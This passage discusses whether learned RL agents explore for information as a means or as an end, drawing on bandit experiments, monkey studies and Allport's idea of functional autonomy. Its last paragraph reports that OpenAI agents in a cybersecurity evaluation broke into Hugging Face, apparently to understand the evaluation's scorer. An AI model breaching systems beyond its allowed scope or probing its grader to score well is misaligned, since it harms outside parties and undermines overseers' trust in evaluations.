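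Monkeys come close to passing the test when they give up juice to learn a gamble's outcome early, even though they can't use the information. Nobody seems to have run exactly this test on a meta-trained agent. Rentschler and Roberts did something similar by changing the task after every attempt, but they measured reward, not whether the agent kept exploring. In some of their grid trials, the agent reached the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. We would expect this if exploration were only a means, but the agent might instead have learned simply to repeat whatever had worked.

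Wang and colleagues' agent stopped using the informative eleventh machine after one pull, but a curious agent would have stopped too, because it would already have its answer. A better test would give the agent only one pull. If it chose the informative machine and accepted an average of 0.55 instead of 1.4, it would be following a habit or giving up reward for knowledge it couldn't use. Moving the informative machine, and giving the agent a way to find it, would help distinguish the two.

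The test's result is easier to predict for an agent with a built-in bonus, as long as training continues. Elmoznino and colleagues trained their policies only on a curiosity reward, so making the information useless for other purposes would not reduce that reward.

### When means become ends

A desire can also start as a means to something else and later become independent of it. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this *functional autonomy* in 1937. One of his examples was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker, yet he still longs for the sea. Allport thought that many adult motives develop like this, and that tracing them back to an original need does little to explain what keeps them going.

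If Allport is right, a learned explorer could come to want information for its own sake. Suppose an agent has trained on thousands of tasks in which investigating first always led to a higher reward. Training would have favoured investigating equally whether the agent did it because it calculated the benefit or because it simply liked to investigate. The liking may be easier to learn, since the agent doesn't have to work out the benefit each time. Training on tasks in which information is sometimes useless would favour an agent that calculates, because it wouldn't waste effort looking when there was nothing to gain.

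Sceptics can reply that a motive that looks independent may still serve some other desire. The banker may miss the company of other sailors or the admiration he used to get. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learned value fades if the expected reward stops coming and the agent keeps learning. If the agent's weights are fixed, the value can't fade, and the agent might go on investigating forever after the benefit has gone. But this would be weak evidence for Allport's idea, since a simple habit would last just as long.

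The same uncertainty affects agents outside the laboratory. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in an August 2026 report that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. It isn't publicly known whether their training included a bonus for exploration, or how often it rewarded them for investigating before they acted. Understanding a scorer also helps an agent score well, so they may have wanted to understand it only as a means to a high score.
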